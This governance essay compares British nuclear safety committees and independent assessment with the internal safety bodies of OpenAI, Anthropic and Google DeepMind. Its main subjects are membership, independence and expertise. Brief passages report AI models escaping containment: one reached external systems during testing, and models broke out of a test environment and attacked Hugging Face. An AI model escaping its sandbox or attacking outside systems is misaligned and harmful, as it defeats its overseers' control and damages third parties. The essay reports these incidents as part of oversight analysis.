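# Nuclear safety committees and independent assessment as models for AI developers' internal safety review

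## Who checks safety at a nuclear site and at an AI developer

In an internal safety review, people inside a company question its safety decisions before the company acts on them. Operators of British nuclear sites have done this for decades because their licences require it. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have set up bodies with a similar purpose, mostly since 2023 and mostly voluntarily. In both industries, the people who know a hazardous project best are usually also responsible for finishing it, so a review adds someone else's judgement.

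### The site licence and the safety case

A company that wants to run a reactor in the United Kingdom needs a nuclear site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. The licence holder, or licensee, is legally responsible for safety on the site. Every licence carries the same 36 standard licence conditions (LCs), with small variations for some defence sites. The independent regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), enforces them. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) lists the conditions, which range from fencing the site boundary (LC 2) to keeping enough competent staff (LC 36).

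The conditions usually require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for some purpose, such as training or emergencies. Few specify what to build or how to run it. The licensee has to work out what is adequate for its own plant and defend the answer to inspectors, an approach regulators call goal-setting. This leaves the licensee less freedom than the wording suggests, because ONR can require it to submit any part of the arrangements for approval. Once a part is approved, the licensee cannot change it unless ONR agrees.

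LC 14 applies this method to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The licensee has to justify safety in every phase of an installation's life, from design through operation to decommissioning. It must have arrangements for assessing its safety cases as well as writing them, and LC 15 requires it to review old cases periodically. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, trace the use of safety cases in aerospace and the car industry as well, and stress that a safety case argues for safety in a given context. For example, a case for running a reactor at one power level does not cover running it at a higher one.

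The licensee writes the safety case. The regulator, ONR, may ask for a copy and may find fault with it, but the licensee remains responsible for showing that the plant is safe.

### Five layers of checking

Suppose a licensee wants to replace a pump in a reactor's cooling system. The line managers who run the plant must satisfy themselves that the change is safe, and engineers write the safety case for it. All the other checks depend on this work. The regulator, ONR, expects that the roles of advisers and challengers "do not remove or replace the primary responsibility of line management", according to its 2023 guide for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge*.

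People who had no part in writing the safety case then review it. The industry calls this independent nuclear safety assessment (INSA), or at some sites independent peer review. ONR looks for it on all new safety cases and on any modification that may affect nuclear safety, with more scrutiny where the hazard is greater. INSA assessors concentrate on the argument, checking whether the evidence about the new pump supports what the engineers claim for it.

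The internal oversight function, which licensees call "independent oversight" or "internal regulation", is a standing team of qualified staff who check the site as well as the documents. They audit whether people follow the arrangements, inspect plant (sometimes unannounced), observe work as it happens and look for the root causes of incidents. When the new pump is ready to go into service, the team's agreement may be one of the conditions for releasing a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until a named person or body releases it. ONR ordinarily expects a licensee to have such a function or something equivalent. The team reports to the most senior nuclear safety director, and from there to the board, rather than through the managers who want the pump running.

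Some matters also go to the nuclear safety committee (NSC), which LC 13 requires every licensee to set up and consult. At least one member must be independent of the licensee's operation. The NSC considers proposals and gives advice in formal meetings, and the licensee must send ONR a full record within 14 days. ONR must also approve the committee's terms of reference before the licensee may form it, so, unusually for an internal committee, the company cannot quietly narrow the NSC's remit.

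ONR is outside the company. It inspects the site, and the licensee needs its consent for some steps. It can also issue directions that the licensee must obey, including to shut down an operation.

Not every change passes through all five layers, and the layers don't work strictly in sequence, since the oversight function operates all year round. ONR asks for a graded approach, with more challenge for activities that matter more to nuclear safety. Where the hazard is serious, it wants the layers to overlap. Independent challenge should duplicate existing barriers, such as supervision and monitoring, and be diverse enough to catch different kinds of failure. ONR is applying to human judgement the same reasoning that leads engineers to fit a second pump so that a single breakdown does not stop the cooling.

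ONR also has a practical motive, because when it trusts a licensee's internal challenge, it can send its inspectors where they are needed more.

The guide describes what inspectors look for. ONR warns licensees against treating it as legal requirements, and a licensee may organise its checks differently if it can show that its approach works. The guide is good evidence of what the British regulator considers sound practice, but much weaker evidence of what happens on any particular site.

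### Why ONR separates challenge from advice

ONR defines challenging a decision that could affect nuclear safety as questioning it and insisting that someone explain or justify it. The demand for justification matters most because it puts the burden on the person who made the decision. A reviewer whose comments the project team is free to ignore has not challenged the decision in this sense.

Independence is "freedom from conditions that threaten the ability of an individual" to do the job without bias. Under ONR's test, which an outsider could apply, an independent person has no direct line responsibility for the activity, has no vested interest in it and took no part in developing the idea or decision under review. That person also has to know enough to question the reasoning.

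ONR treats advice as a separate job that works alongside independent challenge. An adviser helps managers make good decisions about which hazards to consider, which standards apply and how to build the safety case. Advisers are often not independent and may share responsibility for the work, and ONR does not object to this. Good advice leads to fewer badly conceived proposals, so the company relies less on the challengers to catch them.

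An engineer who has spent three months helping a team shape its safety case has a stake in the result. If the same engineer later reviews the case, they are in effect checking their own work. ONR therefore looks for a clear separation between staff who advise line management and staff who challenge it, if necessary in different teams. It also expects that nobody assesses their own work.

A body's title is a poor indication of its function. Under LC 13 the NSC gives the licensee "consideration and advice", but its independent member is there to bring an outside view, and under ONR's guide the committee should challenge as well as advise. It is safer to ask what a body's members had to do with a proposal before it reached them, and this applies equally to AI companies.

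### Safety frameworks and the stages of a model's life

No AI developer holds the equivalent of a nuclear site licence. The closest thing to a common set of rules is the safety framework, a policy in which a developer sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, thirteen more companies agreed to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three of the early frameworks. All three included tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, as well as conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fell short. They were vaguer about accountability. The companies said they intended to explore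 oversight by boards or third parties.

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical under its *Preparedness Framework*. It does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Governments have begun to regulate what these policies cover. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework deals with risks of severe harm, including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It also names the legal entities responsible for compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland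 Limited in the EU. A nuclear site licence also begins by establishing which company is responsible.

OpenAI says that, for release decisions, it documents why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This is close to the core of a safety case. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026). But in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

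The August incident also shows why the stages of a model's life need separate names. During training, the developer is still changing the model, which may already be running code and using tools. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Release makes the model available to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows the same division. The company isolates models in sealed-off computing environments during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal deployment, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale after release.

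A company that reviewed safety only before release would miss the first two stages, and the early frameworks concentrated on deployment. Coverage of internal use is still uneven. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models deployed externally, but to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. For its Astra model, however, OpenAI required an evaluation of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, before broader internal deployment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success.

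### The bodies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) dates from the first version of the Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It consists of leaders from different parts of the company, and it recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The SAG has no outside members, although it may consult outside experts.

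The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above the SAG and answers to a different authority. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. After the review, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee of the board, as described in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until the company has resolved the safety concerns.

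After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the SSC remained a committee of the board of the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the SSC's remit covers safety practices at both. The committee's newer members include Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later for the US government's AI standards centre.

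Outsiders may find it hard to tell how many such bodies OpenAI has. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and a Mission Advisory Council as the three bodies responsible for overseeing safety at the company. All three writers had worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until it dismissed them.

Anthropic gives the central role to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who must see that the company carries out its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The post dates from the first version of that policy in 2023, under which the officer reported on progress and shortcomings to the board and the company's outside trustees. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. By ONR's test, an executive who also leads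 the company's science belongs to line management. Anthropic's main written argument about safety is its risk report, a periodic assessment of how much risk its models pose. A separate internal team reviewed the pilot version in 2025.

Those trustees form the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which Anthropic announced in September 2023. The trust's main power is to elect members of the company's board. According to Anthropic (2026), the announcement that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had joined, the trust appoints its own new members, and they are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, followed in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the company's planned stock market listing to put growing pressure on the arrangement. The trustees also contribute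 a closing commentary to the company's yearly public benefit report. Because they influence the company mainly by choosing directors, the LTBT is more like a special class of shareholder than an NSC.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under the 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model's test results reach an "alert threshold", the company prepares a response plan and submits it to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" for approval. The framework's examples are Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council of its parent, Google. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, led the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The company also reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of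 the framework's critical capability levels. Because the framework joins the three examples with "and/or", it leaves open which council decides in a given case, and an inspector used to LC 13 would probably ask about that early on.

### Who has compared the two

The comparison with nuclear power comes partly from AI developers. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and names aviation and nuclear power as the standard of rigour. It says matching them will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before. OpenAI thus concedes that its present documents fall short of nuclear safety cases, and it gives no date for meeting that standard.

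*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt from outside the companies to apply established risk management to AI development. Most of the group worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how developers manage risk. They observed that developers had written their safety frameworks largely without reference to the risk management literature. From nuclear power and aviation they took probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace an initial fault forward to its possible consequences and a failure back to its possible causes, so that they can estimate the risk numerically. They also asked developers to state how much risk they accept, as aviation regulators do.

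Campos and colleagues draw less on nuclear power in their proposals for who should check whom, and mainly on corporate risk management, banking supervision and the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Under these proposals, senior managers own particular risks and make the decisions. A chief risk officer, supported by a central team, advises and challenges them but does not make those decisions. The board oversees management, and internal auditors report directly to a board committee. The group warns that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. They mention the LTBT as an example of a body outside the board that does similar work.

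The central risk team in the SaferAI design both supports and challenges managers, whereas ONR tries to keep those roles separate. Combining them has some advantages, because advisers who work close to a project learn of problems early, and a young company may not have enough experts to staff two teams. The drawback is that the challengers come to share the project's assumptions, which leaves the auditors to notice this. The auditors are the truly independent layer in the SaferAI design, and they test whether the process and the safeguards work. ONR wants independence sooner, when someone reads the safety case for a particular change.

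The table below matches each nuclear layer with the nearest arrangement at each developer. It includes a row for the board because ONR expects a licensee's board to have independent directors and, ideally, a director for safety. At OpenAI, two bodies share the work of an NSC. The SAG considers individual proposals but has no outside members, who sit instead on the SSC, one level up. The INSA and oversight entries for OpenAI come from its September 2026 guidelines, which provide for a "dissent report" by another team member and for auditors with enough access to verify a safety case. A dash means the company arrangements described above include no counterpart.

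| UK nuclear site | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site licence with standard conditions | – | – | – |
| Line management | Company leadership | Company leadership, including the RSO | Company leadership |
| Safety case | Safety documentation for training; written justification for release | Risk report | Safety case at critical capability levels |
| INSA | Dissent report on training safety cases | Internal team's review of the 2025 pilot risk report | – |
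| Internal oversight function | Auditors with access to training safety cases | – | – |
| NSC | SAG (staff only) | – | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council (staff only) |
| Independent directors and a safety director on the board | SSC | Directors whom the LTBT elects | – |
| ONR | Disclosure duties under Californian and EU law | Disclosure duties under Californian and EU law | Disclosure duties under Californian and EU law |

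## Choosing reviewers who are independent and competent

A licensee appoints the members of its own nuclear safety committee (NSC), so it could in principle choose people who never object. Licence Condition 13 (LC 13) limits this with rules on the number of members, their skills and paperwork. No comparable rules bind OpenAI or Anthropic, but the LC 13 rules can serve as a checklist for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

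### The membership rules in LC 13

An NSC must have at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. The committee may give advice only at a properly constituted meeting, except under a special procedure for urgent safety proposals. If its only independent member is ill, the committee cannot do its ordinary work, so the licensee has a good reason to appoint several independent members.

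As soon as the licensee appoints someone to the committee, it must send ONR the person's name, qualifications, current posts and relevant experience. If ONR replies that it does not agree to the appointment, the person must leave the committee. LC 13 lists no grounds that ONR must establish before objecting.

LC 13 requires the committee to be competent "taken as a whole". Between them, the members need enough knowledge to consider any matter likely to come before the committee and to advise on it with authority. An expert on reactor physics can therefore serve alongside someone who knows how operators make mistakes. The right mix of expertise changes over time, because the committee considers different matters when a site is under construction than when it is closing down.

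These minimums are low enough that a committee of six employees and one outsider would satisfy the wording. Inspectors check more than the minimums, using ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* on LC 13 (current issue March 2026). They check whether the balance between internal and independent members is appropriate, whether the licensee periodically reviews the competence of each member and of the whole committee, and how often internal members send deputies. A deputy may attend if the chair agrees beforehand but does not count towards the quorum, so a busy executive cannot remain a member in name only and leave the work to a junior colleague.

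### ONR's test of independence

For NSC members, ONR turns its general rule against vested interests into a question about benefit. A member is not independent if they gain, or are likely to gain, anything from the licensee beyond their fee for sitting on the committee. ONR then works through the common cases:

- Employees and directors of the licensee are not independent, and neither are its contractors and consultants.
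- Retired staff with no executive function may serve as independent members, but never as the only one.
- People whose employer does work for the licensee may count as independent only if effective internal barriers demonstrably separate them from that work.
- People from a sister company in the same group may count too, though ONR then looks for a balance of members that keeps the committee genuinely independent.

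The words "likely to gain" extend the test to future benefits, so someone negotiating for a job with the licensee would fail it even before receiving anything.

An outsider can apply this kind of test because benefits usually leave records, such as contracts and share registers. Loyalty is harder to trace. An engineer who spent thirty years at a power station may defend its practices without gaining financially, which is presumably why ONR does not let a retired employee be the only independent voice.

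ONR also expects licensees to appoint internal members to the committee. These members should feel able to challenge the company and to advise independently as far as they reasonably can, even though it employs them. Everyone declares conflicts of interest to the chair at the start of a meeting, and the minutes record them.

### How ONR approved the Sizewell C committee

The regulator, ONR, applied these rules to Sizewell C, a power station under construction on the Suffolk coast. The site licence came into force on 7 May 2024, and the next day the licensee asked ONR to approve its NSC's terms of reference. *Approval of Nuclear Safety Committee Terms of Reference* (2025) gives ONR's reasons for agreeing.

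The licensee proposed ten members, five of them independent, and sent their CVs. ONR concluded that all ten were highly qualified, with extensive experience in the nuclear industry or its regulation, and saw no reason to object to any of them.

By then ONR had more evidence than the members' CVs. The company had run a "shadow" committee since 2019, before it held a licence, with largely the same members as the NSC at Hinkley Point C, the power station on which Sizewell C is modelled. An ONR inspector sat in on part of a meeting in June 2020 and reported that members had read the papers and asked "considered and challenging questions". In early 2022 inspectors examined the company's assessment of the committee members' competence and interviewed some of them, including independent members and the outgoing and incoming chairs. ONR kept reading the committee's minutes after that.

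Several people sit on the committees for both Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, and the company intended to keep at least two members in common. ONR considers this an advantage because lessons from Hinkley Point C reach Sizewell C. However, a member who accepted an argument at Hinkley Point C may be slow to question it at Sizewell C, a drawback that ONR's report does not discuss.

ONR also considered the investors' access to the committee. Under the shareholders' agreement, directors they appoint may read the committee's papers and attend its meetings as observers. After satisfying itself that shareholders would not decide matters of nuclear safety, ONR judged that this access would not affect how the committee works.

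The published report doesn't name the members or detail their financial ties, so the public has to trust that ONR checked them. It is easier to trust a regulator that has watched the committee at work and can remove a member than the company itself.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC took its present form in September 2024, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left it (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). That left Zico Kolter as chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as members. Altman's departure removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but all four remaining members were OpenAI directors.

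ONR does not accept a licensee's directors as independent, because they share responsibility for running it. A director who has approved a product plan has some stake in the launch going ahead. The rule is harder to apply at OpenAI because the nonprofit foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, have each had a board since the restructuring of October 2025. The company is the closer match to a licensee.

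When the restructuring took effect, Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend every company board meeting as an observer and see the information the board receives about AI safety decisions. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum of understanding with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, which names only Kolter and Bonta. The other three SSC members sat on both boards, so they would not count as independent under ONR's rule, whatever their personal qualities.

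OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that, within a year, at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In early September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by critics of the restructuring, found that the company had not yet named one. Apart from Kolter, the two boards were identical. In July, OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. Neither is known to have joined the SSC, but both sit on the board that the SSC reports to and draws its members from.

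On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to fulfil the promise about seven weeks early. It also gave the SSC a second member without a vote on that board.

Christiano is a good test case because he used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, where he also contributed to the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. ONR would treat him much like a retired employee, who is acceptable as long as he is not the only independent member. Kolter's presence meets that condition. The announcement does not mention pay, or whether Christiano still holds shares from his time at the company. Shares would disqualify him under ONR's test, because a decision to delay a model could change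 their value.

He has kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced models. He recuses himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which protects the government from a conflict of interest. The announcement describes no similar recusal at OpenAI, where he could have to consider how a model performed in CAISI's tests.

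Neither Kolter nor Christiano answers to the company's shareholders, but the foundation they help govern is a large shareholder. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. The foundation uses that wealth to fund its charitable work, so its directors have an institutional reason to want the company to do well even if they gain nothing personally. A fee-only test of individuals does not detect this interest.

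OpenAI relies on legal duties to separate the loyalties of directors who sit on both boards. The company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. They must also take annual training on their duties to each board. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver this training, so the company helps train its overseers.

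### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT has five seats. Chris Stubbs became the fourth sitting trustee when he joined in October 2026. Kahn lists the others as Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; and Ben Bernanke.

On paper, they come closer to ONR's standard than most of the SSC does. None of them works for Anthropic or sits on its board. According to Anthropic, they hold no equity, take no share of profits, and are paid only for their time and service. This is almost exactly the exception ONR makes for committee fees. But Anthropic has not said how much it pays, and the amount matters because a fee that makes up a large part of someone's income can be as hard to give up as a salary.

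Two of the four trustees run nonprofit organisations, which may also affect their independence. In October, Anthropic announced a fund that will hold 5% of its shares and give money to philanthropic organisations, among other uses. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, the fund would be worth about $48 billion. There is no sign that either trustee's organisation will receive a grant, but ONR's test covers likely benefits, so the trust would do well to decide in advance what happens if one applies.

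A harder case is that of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, whom Anthropic appointed to the trust in January 2026. In August he became the company's first chief global affairs officer (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee, but for part of those seven months he was presumably overseeing the company while discussing employment with it. The other trustees now know that such a move is possible. A waiting period of a year or two between serving on the trust and working for the company would be a simple remedy.

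The trustees consult the company about new members but make the choice themselves. In this respect the trust is more independent than an NSC, whose members the licensee appoints after consulting the chair. But ONR can refuse an NSC member, and no outsider has that power over a trustee. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) adds in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that trustees serve one-year terms and that the trust agreement is not public. A trustee who keeps disagreeing with the others therefore needs their votes every year to stay. Four days before Anthropic filed for its stock market listing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, also described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed.

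Vacancies weaken the arrangement too. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, which should give its choices a majority on the board. But in early October, loops found that one of those four seats was empty, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, was entitled to break a tie. LC 13 guards against the effects of such vacancies by setting a minimum membership and a quorum.

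The table applies ONR's test to each person as if OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic were licensees. Seligman appears because she was one of the four SSC members in 2024. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement named only Kolter and Christiano.

| Member | Main post or background | On the company's board? | What an inspector would ask about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (SSC chair) | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Observer only | The foundation's stake in the company; any paid work for AI companies | Independent if he has no other benefit |
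| Paul Christiano (SSC) | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; adviser at CAISI | Observer only | Any shares kept from his years at OpenAI | Acceptable as former staff, alongside Kolter |
| Adam D'Angelo (SSC) | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Quora's dealings with OpenAI | Not independent |
| Paul Nakasone (SSC) | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Yes | Other paid roles | Not independent |
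| Nicole Seligman (SSC in 2024) | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes, in November 2025 | Other paid roles | Not independent |
| Neil Buddy Shah (LTBT chair) | Chief executive of a health charity | No | Grants or contracts from Anthropic to the charity | Independent if there are none |
| Richard Fontaine (LTBT) | Chief executive of a think tank | No | Grants or contracts from Anthropic to the think tank | Independent if there are none |
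| Ben Bernanke (LTBT) | Economist at the Brookings Institution | No | Other paid roles | Independent if he has no other benefit |
| Chris Stubbs (LTBT) | Professor at Harvard University | No | Research funding from Anthropic | Independent if there is none |

Both bodies would pass the rule that requires one independent member. Neither has the seven members that LC 13 demands.

### Range of expertise

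OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a fair idea of what the SSC has to deal with, since it tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research itself.

The committee is strong in two of the three. Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, and OpenAI describes his research as mainly on safety, alignment and model robustness. Christiano specializes in alignment. Nakasone ran US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer, and according to Inside Philanthropy he is the only director left from the board that briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. None of the known members is a biologist or chemist. An NSC with a comparable gap would be expected to fill it, or at least to explain whose advice it relies on.

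Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the trustees have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The company has used the same list since it first described the trust. Fontaine covers national security, having worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Shah covers social enterprise. Bernanke advises on the economic effects of AI. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and has written about how to keep research reproducible when AI models give different answers to the same question. But none of the four has made a career in AI safety, the first field on the list.

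Mowshowitz (2026) similarly wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic could answer that governance is the trust's main job. Choosing directors takes judgement about people, and a former central banker has plenty of practice at that. But someone at the top has to be able to tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and a trust without this skill will find it harder to recognise it in candidates for the board.

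The board has its own safety and risk committee, which had two members when Anthropic filed in October. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names them as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Narasimhan has useful experience in an industry where regulators demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale. But two people make a very small committee for the whole range of risks that Anthropic writes about, and neither comes from AI research. Anthropic has also put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules allow this because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company".

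### Staff

A well-chosen committee can still fail if its members have too little time. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and at least three of them have demanding jobs elsewhere. In 2026 they had to oversee OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Part-time directors can't read that much material themselves, so they depend either on their own staff or on summaries from the company under investigation.

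Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to support the SSC, although the foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes. In court in May 2026, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and called it a "grantmaking organization". The restructuring terms require the company to give the foundation staff and resources free of charge, but the detailed agreement is not public.

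The group has campaigned against the restructuring, and it infers a lack of staff from a lack of announcements, so its finding is weaker than an audit's would be. The finding also predates Christiano's appointment and could be out of date. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of these staff. Where they come from matters as much as how many there are. Analysts on loan from the company would later return to it, so they would have reason to be careful about what they wrote.

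Even less is known about the trust. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trustees' role and the basis of their pay but didn't mention any staff working for them. At least three of the four trustees also have full-time jobs.

An NSC needs less help of this kind because it does not assess safety cases itself. ONR insists that the committee should have no direct responsibility for independent nuclear safety assessment, which other people carry out before the papers reach it. If a developer lacks those assessors, its top committee has to do more work with less information.

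### Are there enough independent experts?

Developers can object that very few people both understand the most capable models and have no tie to a company that builds them. People mostly learn this by working on such models, usually inside those companies. Those who leave may keep shares, and academics may depend on developers for access or research money. If a committee excluded all of them, it might be left with distinguished people who cannot follow the technical argument, and the company could easily get a bad safety case approved.

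Christiano's appointment supports the objection. He gained some of his expertise at OpenAI. To join the SSC, he had to give up model evaluations at CAISI, so his appointment improved OpenAI's oversight but somewhat weakened the government's.

Independent AI experts are scarce, but ONR's rules require fewer of them than the objection implies. The committee as a whole must be competent, and at least one member must be independent. The others can be employees with deep technical knowledge, if they are willing to challenge their employer. By May 2024, sixteen companies had published a safety framework or agreed to publish one. If each needed one independent AI expert, they would need sixteen in total. If each appointed five independent members, as Sizewell C did, they would need eighty people. Most of those could be experts in security, biology, law or the management of dangerous technologies,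 and many such experts have never worked for an AI developer.

The nuclear industry is also short of independent, competent reviewers, and most of ONR's exceptions help licensees cope with that shortage. ONR conditionally allows retired staff, people from sister companies and members shared between two power stations, although all of them have some connection to the licensee or its group. An AI developer could similarly allow former employees who have sold their shares, as long as someone with no history at the company serves alongside them. It could also let independent members hire their own technical staff, who need not be famous or impartial by temperament as long as they answer to the committee.

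Independent, competent reviewers are easier to find in nuclear power than in AI. Britain has had decades to produce retired nuclear engineers and former inspectors, and Sizewell C could recruit from both groups. AI has hardly any former regulators, and most of its former employees left recently. Developers will therefore probably have to accept members with past ties for some years. That makes it more important to disclose those ties. It also weakens any excuse for appointing people with current ones, because a member of the SSC can understand language models without also being a director of OpenAI Group PBC.

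ONR's test has another gap, because it would admit a researcher whom the company had dismissed if that person held no shares. Such people may know the models better than any professor does, and the three former OpenAI researchers who wrote an open letter to the company's safety bodies are examples. But a grievance can distort judgement as much as a salary can. Declaring conflicts at the start of each meeting suits this case better than a rule about money, because the chair can then decide which items the member should sit out.

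### What evidence would show that membership is sound

The easiest evidence to produce is a current list of members, showing their other posts, when they joined, and why former members left. A register of interests should go with it, listing each member's shares, including those from past employment, their fee for serving, and any money that passes between the company and their employer. ONR receives the CV of every NSC member. For an AI developer without such a regulator, publication is the nearest substitute.

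To show that the members are competent, the developer could list each risk in its safety framework in a table, alongside the members with relevant expertise. Such a table would have quickly shown that the SSC lacked a biologist and the LTBT lacked an AI safety specialist. The developer should update the table when the framework changes or a member leaves.

Attendance records and staff numbers would show whether the members have the means to use what they know. The restructuring terms require OpenAI to publish an annual report. Not For Private Gain asked the company to include specific figures, comparable from year to year, for the funding, personnel and model access it gives the SSC. Anthropic could do the same for the trust in its own annual report. The trustees' commentary takes up two pages of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

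Documents like these show that the members are able to ask hard questions. To find out whether they do, an outsider has to watch them or talk to them, as ONR's inspectors did at Sizewell C years before they approved the committee. OpenAI's agreement with California may make this possible, because it entitles the attorney general to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and those experts could ask to sit in on an SSC meeting.

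## Having the safety argument assessed by someone who did not write it

A nuclear safety committee (NSC) may consider several proposals in one meeting, so its members can question a safety case but don't have time to rework its calculations. Assessors do that beforehand, in the independent nuclear safety assessment (INSA). AI developers have begun to arrange similar checks on their safety arguments, by colleagues or by outside organisations.

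### How an INSA works

The licensee commissions the INSA under LC 14 and pays for it. Some licensees employ assessors and others hire consultants, but ONR cares more about whom the assessors answer to. They may have other duties, but while they assess a case they should report to people who are not responsible for delivering the project. In the cooling pump example, the manager who wants the replacement running by June may ask for an assessment, but should not pick the assessor or decide the assessor's pay.

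The assessor also needs a right of access to information. *Independent Oversight* (2024, last updated March 2025) is a guide from the Safety Directors Forum, which brings together senior managers from every company with a UK site licence. It covers independent oversight in general and sets no minimum standards. It recommends that a director give the oversight function a written mandate, endorsed at the top of the company, that grants authority to go anywhere and look at anything and notes any exclusions. An assessor who finds that a supplier's test results are missing can then cite the mandate to request them, instead of relying on the project team's goodwill.

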